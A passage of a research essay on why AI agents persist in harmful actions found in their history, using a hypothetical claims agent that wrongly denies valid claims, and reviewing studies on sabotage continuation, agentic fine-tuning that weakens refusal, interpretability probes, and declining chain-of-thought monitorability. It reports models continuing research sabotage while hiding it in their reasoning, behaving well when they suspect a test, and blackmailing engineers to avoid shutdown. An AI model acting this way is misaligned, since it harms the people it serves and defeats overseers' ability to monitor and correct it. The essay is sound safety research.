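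The rates are comparable within a column but not across columns, because between April and June AISI made the simulated workplace more realistic and replaced the pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with the released ones. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%, while Opus 4.7's rose slightly from zero. Mythos 5's June rate was therefore seven times Mythos Preview's June rate, but only double Mythos Preview's April rate.

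The figures for concealment changed even more. In June, reasoning and output didn't match in 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, and in 68% of those where Mythos Preview did. The July figures are 15.6% and 5.0%, but they must be shares of a larger group, because Opus 5 continued the sabotage only twice and has a mismatch rate of 1.6%.

### Why low rates may mislead

All the models could reliably tell these tests from real use when asked. In April, Opus 4.7 also mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test more often than the other models did, so its 0% may partly reflect behaving well because it suspected it was being observed. The later tests reduced such remarks, but AISI notes that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The scenarios also cover only one kind of harm.

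A model might also decline to continue because it detects that someone else wrote the history. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and then asked the models whether the earlier turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the planted histories. The researchers had no genuine record of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly for comparison, so the figure could reflect disapproval of the behaviour rather than recognition that the history was planted. Kirk and colleagues found that their four models rarely recognised planted histories, so this is less of a concern for the April results.

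AISI gives several reasons for testing continuation even though an agent may never encounter such a history in practice. One is that an agent could start a harmful task because it is unsure what the user intends, and learn only later that the work is harmful. The claims agent is in a similar position at step six.

### Harm that serves the task

The 13.6% for Mythos 5 looks low compared with its behaviour in the replays of the July incident, where it continued its attack in all 25 runs even after 16 clarifications. Goal commitment could explain the difference. The attack was a way to complete the cybersecurity challenge, so an agent committed to the challenge had a reason to continue. In the sabotage tests, the assigned task is the research itself, which sabotage undermines, so an agent committed to the research should repair the damage.

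However, the replays began from Mythos 5's own worst run, and Anthropic found that choosing histories this way raises the rate of harm. For the June system card, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had several models continue from there. In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more destructive when continuing sessions from their own version. Opus 4.6, for example, did worse on sessions it had begun.

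Anthropic attributes this to how the sessions were selected, not to the model staying consistent with its own work. The Opus 4.6 sessions were collected because Opus 4.6 had gone wrong in them, so they over-represent situations in which that model tends to go wrong. It would probably go wrong in them again even if it could not tell who wrote the history. Anthropic therefore averaged its results over sessions from different models. Tests of self-consistency that use a model's own misconduct need a similar precaution, or researchers may mistake a recurring weakness for self-consistency.

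A fairer comparison would keep the history the same and change only the task. The same record of an agent tampering with a data file could follow either a request that the tampering helps to fulfil or one that it hinders. If Mythos 5 continued tampering much more often in the first case, the difference would be due to the goal.

### What each view predicts about training

All these models had been through instruction tuning and probably also training on multi-step tasks, so the results don't show which stage of training made them continue or stop. The views predict different results if researchers were to give the same harmful history to versions of one model from each stage.

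| View | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Agent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | Continues most often | Continues less, since training has made harmful authors less likely | Changes little |
| Learned self-consistency | Continues equally, whoever is said to have acted | Follows its own past acts more than another's | Depends on whether training rewarded keeping to a plan |
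| Goal commitment | Follows whatever aim the history suggests | Follows the user's goal, but gives up easily | Continues more often when harm serves the task, and less often when it doesn't |

The self-consistency row relies partly on G. and Lindsey's finding that models treat their own text differently only after instruction tuning. The pattern-continuation row would change if agent training included many records of agents behaving badly or well, because those records would change what the model predicts next.

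### Training an agent to search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing all three stages. They used reinforcement learning to train instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (3 to 32 billion parameters) to answer factual questions by searching. They then gave harmful requests to the models from before and after this training, and had another model score their safety from 0 to 100.

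When the models could respond freely, search training made no real difference to refusal. The search-trained Qwen scored 92.5 and the original 91.8, while the search-trained Llama scored 97.1 and the original 96.2. Search training did make a difference when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse. Asked about money laundering, the instruction-tuned Qwen searched for something safe and stopped, while the search-trained version made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the process. Across the experiments, search training lowered the safety of the queries by as much as 69.6%. Base models were the lower bound in the comparison, so instruction tuning had made the models safer and search training undid part of that improvement.

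One harmful search following another looks like pattern continuation, but it could also reflect a commitment to answering the question. Training had rewarded the models for finding answers, and Yang and colleagues observed that they kept searching until they found one. The researchers think the reward also favoured queries that closely matched the user's wording, which is dangerous when the user asks for something harmful.

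One variation counts against the self-consistency explanation. The researchers began the model's reply with a refusal followed by the start of a search. A model acting consistently with its refusal should have searched for something harmless or stopped, but the search-trained models still made harmful searches.

Learning to pursue a task need not have this effect. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for harmful searches, based on the model's internal activity, safety returned to its earlier level within 200 training steps with no loss of accuracy.

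The experiment, though, tests whether a model carries out requests that are harmful from the start, while *History Anchors* tests whether it continues harmful earlier actions under neutral instructions. A model could become more willing to carry out harmful requests without becoming more willing to continue harmful actions already in its history.

### Does agent training weaken refusal?

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found a larger loss of safety from a different training method. They trained five instruction-tuned models to imitate successful agents on harmless tasks, without reinforcement learning. Three of the models learned to navigate websites, and the table shows how they then handled harmful web tasks.

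| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more. They had become better at using websites, which helps with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

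Ability seems to explain much of Llama's change too. Before training it completed 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, and afterwards 67%. The overall rate is

completed = (1 − refused) × completed when not refused.

Completion would have risen from 23.8% to 32.1% if only the refusal rate had changed, and to 45.9% if only the second factor had changed. The lower refusal rate therefore accounts for 8 to 16 points of the 38-point rise, depending on which change we count first. The rest came from greater skill or greater persistence, but we can't tell which from these figures.

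The results for harmful coding tasks are better evidence that refusal weakened, because all five models refused less often after training. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%. Llama still seemed able to refuse after training, because it refused every harmful web task when Hahm and colleagues began its replies with "I can't". The same opening also lowered its success rate on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%.

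Training on agent tasks in particular may not be the cause. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the effects of different harmless datasets on seven chat models. Training on general instructions with helpful answers often weakened refusal. One such dataset, Alpaca, weakened it in all 21 training runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for specific tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although one set of mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

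So refusal can weaken even when nothing in the training data involves tools or long tasks. The demonstrations that Hahm and colleagues used may have weakened refusal for the same reason Alpaca did, by showing a model that always does what it is asked. In that case, the trained agents could refuse less without having become more attached to their goals. A good control would be to train one copy of a model on agent tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary instructions, then compare how often they refuse and how long they persist after obstacles.

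### Repetition across the stages

*K2-Horizon* (2026) follows one large model through several stages of training, though on harmless tasks. The model worked in a live computer terminal, where a command can hang and the model must decide what to do next. Before reinforcement learning, 12.9% of its runs contained a loop, and it often sent the same batch of commands repeatedly.

Reinforcement learning changed what the agent repeated, though it did not make loops less frequent. The agent rarely sent the same commands again, and about half of its repetitions were instructions to wait. A final stage of training on examples made waiting almost the only thing it repeated. When a terminal has stalled, waiting is often sensible, but sending the command again seldom is. Counting repeated actions would have missed this improvement, and could also make an agent pursuing its goal look stuck in a pattern.

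If training changes harmful persistence in a similar way, models could continue harmful tasks at the same rate but for different reasons. A base model might continue a fraud because the record already contains fraud, while an agent-trained model might continue it because it is the quickest way to finish the job.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given the same harmful history to matched base, instruction-tuned and agent-trained versions of one model. Comparing a small model such as GPT-5.4 nano with GPT-5.4 doesn't fill this gap, because both are finished, instruction-tuned products rather than earlier and later stages of one model. They may differ in size, training data and how much of each kind of training they received. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-5.4 chooses a harmful action in 93% of scenarios and nano in 7%.

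Researchers could make the proper comparison with open models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the developers of Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, released the model as it stood after each of three training stages: training on example conversations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The base model is also public. The last stage does not include multi-step tasks, so researchers would have to add that training themselves, perhaps with the method that Yang and colleagues used for search.

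Asking a base model to choose from a list of options would disadvantage it, because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. The experimenters could instead measure the probability each version assigns to several possible next steps in the claims agent's file. One file would contain five wrongful denials issued after the agent had read the clause, and another would contain five correct decisions. The difference between the two files in the probability of wrongly denying the sixth claim would show how strongly the record influences each version. Repeating the test with instructions that reward either fast closure or accurate payment would show whether agent training makes that influence depend on what the denials achieve.

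## What probes and ablations can show about why an agent continues

Two claims agents could wrongly deny the same claim for different reasons, one because it is repeating its earlier denials and the other because it is trying to empty the queue. In behavioural experiments, researchers try to tell such agents apart by changing what the agents read. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also examine and change them directly.

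### Four methods

Suppose researchers want to know whether the claims agent represents which date starts the thirty days. They could record its activations in many runs, label each run "damage" or "discovery", and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe works on runs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

The other methods change the activity and look for a change in behaviour. Ablation removes or blocks part of it. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another, for example from a run in which the agent has read the clause into one in which it hasn't. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h:

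h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The same method could help with the sabotage experiments, where a low rate may partly reflect a model's suspicion that it is in a test.

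A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably recover the first letter of a customer's surname from the claims agent's activations, though no decision depends on it. A powerful probe might also calculate a deadline from dates in the activations, even if the model never did. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent acts differently. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. This could help researchers decide which of the signals they can read are worth changing.

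### A decoded map

The part of the Project Telos study that examined the model's internals used both probes and patching. Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it began reasoning about a move in the grid world. They trained probes to identify what was at given coordinates, such as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39% of the time and a small neural network 76%, so the activations contained information that the linear probe missed.

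The map was coarse. The better probe labelled the goal square correctly 83 to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guess was less than two squares from the goal on average, even on the largest grids. The probe identified walls less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The agent's moves were optimal on these maps 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

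However, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the map did, at 86.9%. When a move went against the map, it was also usually correct on the real grid. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common on the largest grids, as shares of all moves:

mistakes that fitted the map: 0.213 × 0.601 = 12.8%,
correct moves that went against the map: 0.215 × 0.611 = 13.1%.

The agent may have had better information than the probe could extract, since it could still read the real grid while reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that decoding the goal as a single square also discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves fit the decoded maps than the real grid. But a move is more likely to fit one of several maps than a single map, so this is weak evidence that the agent was following any of them.

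### Decoded plans and failed patches

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activity from before reasoning worked better for predicting the first five moves together. Using it, the probe got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% (0.25⁵) for random guessing.

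Random guessing is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a room often moves in the same direction several times, so a probe that encoded only the goal's rough location would beat it. To check that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself, the researchers tested probes of several sizes, and the largest did not consistently do best. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Together, these results suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

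To find out whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied the model's activity between the two runs. Copying it at any one of three layers never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. Copying it at all layers changed the move every time. In 144 control cases where the best move was the same in both runs, the agent's choice never changed.

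The all-layer result does not isolate a goal representation. Copying activations at every layer worked at the tokens describing the grid, where it is much like showing the model a different grid, and at the token just before the answer, where the model may already have chosen its move. The study therefore shows that a model can have a rough map and some information about future moves, but not whether it uses them in the form the probes read.

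The prompt also showed only the current grid, with no record of earlier moves, so literal copying of past actions can't explain how this agent reached the goal. But the experiment can't show what would happen inside the model if a long history favoured one action and the goal favoured another.

### Redirecting game-playing networks

Researchers have had more success redirecting smaller networks trained to play games. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They identified 11 channels, each a grid of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. Changing these values let them partly control where the mouse went without moving the cheese. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because the network acted on the false location.

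The network's goals depended on the context, though, rather than being a single goal that applied everywhere. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to that corner instead of to the cheese. In the online dialogue about stolen computing power, Matt suggested that an AI researcher's goals might also depend on context.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They read the network's planned routes from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the network followed different routes. Arghal and colleagues also cite a network similar to a language model, trained to predict Othello moves, whose internal representation of the board affects its predictions.

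These results show that training can produce goals and plans that direct behaviour. But the maze network's channels have the same layout as the maze, so researchers know where to write a false location. A language-model agent receives its goal as text, and a goal such as "decide each claim under the policy" has no location to change.

### Representational commitment

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs that an agent had settled on an approach. They define representational commitment as the similarity of a model's activations at the same step across repeated runs. This differs from commitment to a goal, because the runs could instead have settled on a method, a reading of the evidence or a mistake.

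They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, with ten runs per question. For each question and step, they calculated

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs,

where hᵢ is the activation at the end of that step in run i, and the cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. They compared this similarity with the variation in the length of the runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps have a variation of 0.04, while runs of 5 and 25 steps have a variation of 0.67.

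Questions with more similar activations at step four had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. The relationship also appeared in two other models, and the correlation reached −0.83 for Llama on a different set of questions. A classifier given only three partial runs per question could distinguish more consistent questions from less consistent ones fairly well.

Most of this may be because runs that retrieved the same documents had similar activations and then behaved similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in length (correlation −0.63) better than the activations did. After Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the activations had no significant relationship with consistency. There was also no relationship on hard questions (−0.02). Activations were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

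The researchers next kept the earlier documents fixed and, after step three, added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy. Variation in length was 28% lower than with filler text of the same length. It was 15% lower than with no addition, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy. Filler raised the average similarity of activations from 0.922 with no addition to 0.979, but did not make the agent more consistent. In a steering trial on five questions, variation fell for two and stayed the same or rose slightly for the other three.

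If ten copies of the claims agent had similar activations at step four, they might all have settled on counting from the day of the damage, but any of the three views could explain why. The similarity also doesn't show whether the copies would change how they count at step six, since Mehta and Datta did not test whether settled agents reject a correction. An experimenter could test this by showing every copy the full clause and checking whether those that had settled earlier were slower to use it.

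### Checking an earlier intention

Learned self-consistency would be more plausible if models could distinguish actions they had intended from ones that merely appear in their history. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this for single words in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one example, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's answer to a question about a crooked painting. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident.

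Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a direction representing bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and could invent a reason for having said it. Adding a direction for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and partly on how well the word fitted the question.

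G. and Lindsey's haggis experiment, which used a form of activation patching, supported the same conclusion. But both experiments measured models' answers about a word's origin, so they don't show that an intended act has more influence on what an agent does next. To test this, an experimenter could give the claims agent five planted denials and change its internal activity before each one so that it accepted the denial as one it had intended. If the agent then denied more of the valid claims that followed than it did with the same text and unchanged activity, that would be good evidence for learned self-consistency.

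### Three tests on the claims agent

Three interventions would test the views more directly. They require a model that can work out a deadline from the clause and whose activations researchers can change.

**Disable the copying circuits.** The researchers would disable the induction heads and the function-vector heads, since either kind could continue a pattern. They would then give the agent a valid claim after a history of either wrongful denials or correct decisions, and measure

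influence of history = P(deny | wrongful denials) − P(deny | correct decisions).

Suppose these probabilities are 60% and 10% before the heads are disabled. If they become 12% and 10%, the heads caused most of the history's influence. If both become 40%, that influence has also disappeared, but the agent now makes more mistakes after a good history. It may have lost the ability to carry the thirty-day limit from the clause to the claim.

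**Remove a persona direction.** The researchers would have the model play an official who follows office practice and an honest assistant who reports mistakes, and find the direction v between them as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis. With v scaled to length one, they would then remove everything along it:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v.

If the agent denies claims because it is playing the official, removing the direction v should make denials less common. Removing a random direction should not have this effect. The role-play used to find v should be set in libraries or passport offices and include no insurance claims, because otherwise v might represent a rule about late claims instead of a character.

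Researchers could test the effect of a goal by patching it from one run into another. The agent's goal would be to pay the right amount in one run and to keep waiting times short in the other. In both, it would already have ordered a surveyor's report on each of the last eight claims. The researchers would copy activity representing the goal from the short-wait run into the accurate-payment run before the agent began reasoning about its next claim.

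The next claim should differ between the two runs so that the researchers can tell whether they have copied a goal or just an action. In the short-wait run, the claim is small enough for the agent to pay at once. In the accurate-payment run, it is above the agent's payment limit, so the quickest permitted action is to refer it to a human adjuster. If the agent refers the claim, that would suggest the patch copied the goal. If it tries to pay, that would suggest the patch copied the action. If it requests another surveyor's report, that would suggest the patch had no effect or the history had a stronger one.

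| Test | Pattern continuation | Learned self-consistency | Goal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the copying circuits | The history loses most of its influence | The history keeps its influence | The agent decides correctly before and after, unless the ablation damages its abilities |
| Remove the official's persona | Denials continue, perhaps in a different tone | Denials become less common | The agent keeps pursuing the company's goal |
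| Patch in the short-wait goal | The agent orders another report | The agent orders another report, or explains why it is changing its practice | The agent refers the claim |

The first column assumes literal pattern continuation. A model that predicts what an author with a goal would write, as Andreas describes, could also refer the claim after the patch, so the third test can't distinguish this broader form of pattern continuation from goal commitment.

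### Backup parts and damaged abilities

A part of the network may matter even if removing it has no effect, because another part may do the same job. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found that the maze network stored information about its goal in several places. If either of two heads could copy the claims agent's denials, disabling one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Testing every pair among 100 heads would take 4,950 ablations, and could still miss the effect if three heads did the same job.

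A behaviour can also disappear while the ability behind it remains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods that developers use to make a model forget dangerous information, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods retrain the model, while the three tests change it only temporarily, but an agent that stopped denying claims after an ablation might similarly start again under different instructions.

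Interventions can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and Mehta and Datta found that their steering sometimes disrupted reasoning. To control for this, researchers should disable the same number of randomly chosen heads, or remove a random direction of similar size, and check the agent's performance on unrelated claims.

### When the reasoning isn't written down

Reading the reasoning an agent writes before it acts would be easier than using probes or ablations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning, for example, showed that it had noticed the conflict between its trades and its mandate. But such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

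Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Working out whether a claim is late is much easier, so a model like this could decide to deny one without writing down why.

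*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring thoughts that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The three tests on the claims agent fit this narrower aim because they are meant to identify the cause of one kind of decision, which doesn't require a full account of the model.

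Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace that holds thoughts absent from the model's output. If a translation of the claims agent's activity mentioned its earlier denials just before the agent denied another claim, researchers would have a good idea of what to test, but they would still need to remove or replace that activity to find out whether it caused the new denial.

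## What each view implies for stopping an agent partway

An insurer whose agent keeps denying valid claims can change what the agent reads, choose a model with different training, or rewrite the agent's instructions, but it usually can't examine the model's activations. Which of these three changes should work depends on which of the three views is right.

The insurer can also switch off the program that runs the loop. This works whatever keeps the agent on task, because the model takes no further actions once the program stops calling it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and an interrupted agent may leave a payment sent but not recorded. If an agent stops or changes course by itself, the right remedy depends on the cause.

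| Suspected cause | Remedy | What failure would suggest | Why success could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern in the history | Edit, summarise or delete the history, or have the model think before it acts | The instructions or the model's training keep the agent going | Deleting the history also removes past commitments and leads to follow |
| Staying in character | Train or steer the model towards a character who would stop | The character didn't change, or has little influence on actions | The same training could teach a new rule or a new goal |
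| Commitment to the goal | State when to stop, and rank stopping above completion | The agent didn't see that the condition applied, or something other than the goal drives it | An obedient agent would stop without ever having adopted the goal |

### Starting afresh or from a summary

The best evidence for restarting an agent without its history comes from Xiao and Yu's search agents. Qwen3-Next seldom left a dead end when it had the planted history, but always left when it didn't. However, the planted history contained nothing useful, whereas a real one also contains work the agent needs.

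Suppose the insurer wipes the claims agent's history after step six and then gives it the seventh claim. The agent has no denials left to copy or defend. But the same model with the same instructions misread the reporting limit on the first claim, so it may well misread it again. It also no longer has a record that the company owes money to earlier customers. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar problem when they corrected an agent's history but left the mistake in its plan. The agent's later work got worse as a result.

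A better remedy would be to replace the write-ups of the denials with a short note saying that the limit runs from discovery and that the closed claims need another look. Summaries can lose such notes, though. If each round of compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the note, its chance of surviving ten rounds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The insurer could avoid this by keeping the note in a file that the agent must read before every decision, though this would add a step to each claim.

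The wording of a summary may also matter. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how readily four models repeated an answer suggested in the prompt. When the models had no evidence, the suggestion was their own earlier answer. In that condition, models that committed to an answer repeated the suggestion 84.2% of the time when it was worded tentatively and 95.2% when it was worded confidently. With partial evidence, these figures fell to 29.5% and 53.2%. A summary that labels the old reading "assumed, not checked" should therefore leave the claims agent freer to change its mind than one that states it as fact.

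If a fresh start works, the agent may have been continuing the pattern in its history or trying to stay consistent with it. The insurer could tell these apart by replacing the write-ups with a one-line note that the agent denied five claims under the old reading. This would leave very little text to copy literally, but an agent trying to be consistent would still know what it had done.

Having the model think before it acts doesn't change the history. It helped Qwen3 with the running sum and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reversed goal. But this success is even harder to interpret, because an agent that thinks first can reread its goal, consider what an honest assistant would do, or just recalculate the deadline.

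### Instructions to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu also tested whether an added instruction could get an agent to abandon a wrong answer that the user had suggested and asked it to check. The agent had eight tool calls to search a small collection, in which three firsthand records from the time supported the right answer and three documents written later supported the wrong one.

One instruction was for the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, and another was to open at least one source for each candidate answer. The table gives changes in percentage points. The last column shows how much more often agents opened a document that contradicted the user when told to seek contrary evidence.

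| Model | Accuracy: wrong suggestion | Accuracy: told to seek contrary evidence | Accuracy: told to read both sides | Opened contrary document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +39.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 | +34.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 | +22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
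| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 | +7.0 |

The instruction to seek contrary evidence helped the two GPT models find documents they had been missing. After a wrong suggestion, Luna's searches turned up contrary documents in only 20.5% of runs, compared with 76% when the user suggested nothing. GLM-5 was already opening these documents in most runs, so the instruction must have helped it in some other way. The instruction also raised GLM-5's accuracy by more than the wrong suggestion had lowered it.

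MiniMax opened more contrary documents and became less accurate. Without the instruction, it had already given the suggested answer in about 45% of the runs in which it opened a contrary document. Its difficulty was weighing the evidence, and reading more didn't help.

Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. They added the instructions only when the user's suggestion was wrong, so we don't know how often the instructions would make an agent abandon a correct answer. Mehta and Datta ran a similar check on their instruction to commit to a strategy. With the instruction, the agent still answered correctly and consistently on 88 of the 89 questions where it had done so before. Unlike Xiao and Yu, they also compared their instruction with filler text of the same length.

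If the claims agent had been instructed to search the policy before each denial for anything that would make the claim valid, it might have found the full clause on the first claim. But that result wouldn't show that the agent had been copying its history, since the instruction also describes how a careful claims handler works and makes the company's goal clearer.

### Training with reasons

On the character view, an agent will stop if its character would stop. Anthropic has tested roughly this kind of character training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of the tests, averaged over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

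| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

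Every example in the first set showed the agent declining a temptation very similar to the one in the tests, yet training on these examples helped only a little. To get better replies, the researchers had Claude write them with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to reject deception. They removed those instructions before training. The new replies more often explained why the agent was declining.

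In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. The content of the assistant's replies mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Training on test-like dilemmas also failed to improve results on a broader audit, while training on the advice conversations produced the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, an insurer that trained its agent only on late water-damage claims might fix the agent's behavior on those claims but leave it just as stubborn about disputed repair bills.

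Some evidence suggests that character explains these results. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that the model's earlier safety training, mostly on chats, hadn't covered agents, so it fell back on what an AI usually does in a dramatic story. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

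But the training could also have changed the model's goals. In one example, the trained model faced replacement by a system with different aims. It reasoned that the company's leaders had the right to decide this, and that a conflict with its own goal did not justify resisting. Cohen and Levesque would say it had stopped believing in its reason for the goal. An experimenter could train a model on stories about an assistant who reports its own mistakes, then give it the claims queue under a different name. If the benefit mostly disappeared, the model had learned something about a character. If it remained, the model had probably learned a more general rule or goal.

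None of these tests involves telling an agent to abandon ordinary work after a hundred steps. The benefits persisted through further reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness and didn't reward agents for finishing long tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents, so the problem has not gone away.

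Steering a model along a persona direction, as Lu and colleagues did, is quicker than retraining it. However, they steered towards the default Assistant, which may be the diligent persona that keeps the agent working through the claims queue.

### Training an agent to decline or hand over

Developers can also train for stopping directly. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about subjects such as cryptocurrency, sport and weather that nobody could answer in advance, so the models should always have declined. As the researchers supplied more evidence, the share of questions the models answered rose from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrency and from 4.2% to 36.8% for sport. When the evidence was unrelated, the models answered only 3.5% of the time, so the amount of text alone didn't cause the rise.

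Training on 540 cases removed this tendency, but a version trained on 516 cases still failed, which suggests that the result can depend on what the training set includes. A claims agent with many reports on file might make the same mistake and issue a decision even though none of the reports shows when the customer found the leak.

An agent that shouldn't decide can hand the claim to a person. If p is the chance that its decision is right, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a human review, it should hand over when

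(1 − p) × L > c.

If a wrong decision costs $2,000 and a review costs $50, the agent should hand over any claim it is less than 97.5% likely to get right. Suppose it is 90% likely to be right about a claim but estimates 99%. It will calculate an expected loss of $20 and decide the claim itself, when the true expected loss is $200.

Models do misjudge their accuracy in this way. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models differ greatly in when they hand over a decision, and that a smaller and a larger model from the same family can err in opposite directions. So an insurer can't assume that a newer version of its model will hand over the same claims. Models made nearly optimal decisions when they were told the costs and used thinking. Further training on examples worked even better, including in new subject areas.

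If stating the costs were enough to fix the claims agent, it probably lacked information about what the company wanted. That would be evidence against the idea that its history strongly influenced it. But the tasks in *Act or Escalate?* were yes-or-no predictions, with no half-finished work to give up. Training that better matched the claims agent's situation would use long runs that go wrong partway, and reward the agent for noticing, reporting and repairing the damage. The method in *The Cost of Failure* instead teaches agents to make fewer failed calls.

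### Ranking human control above completion

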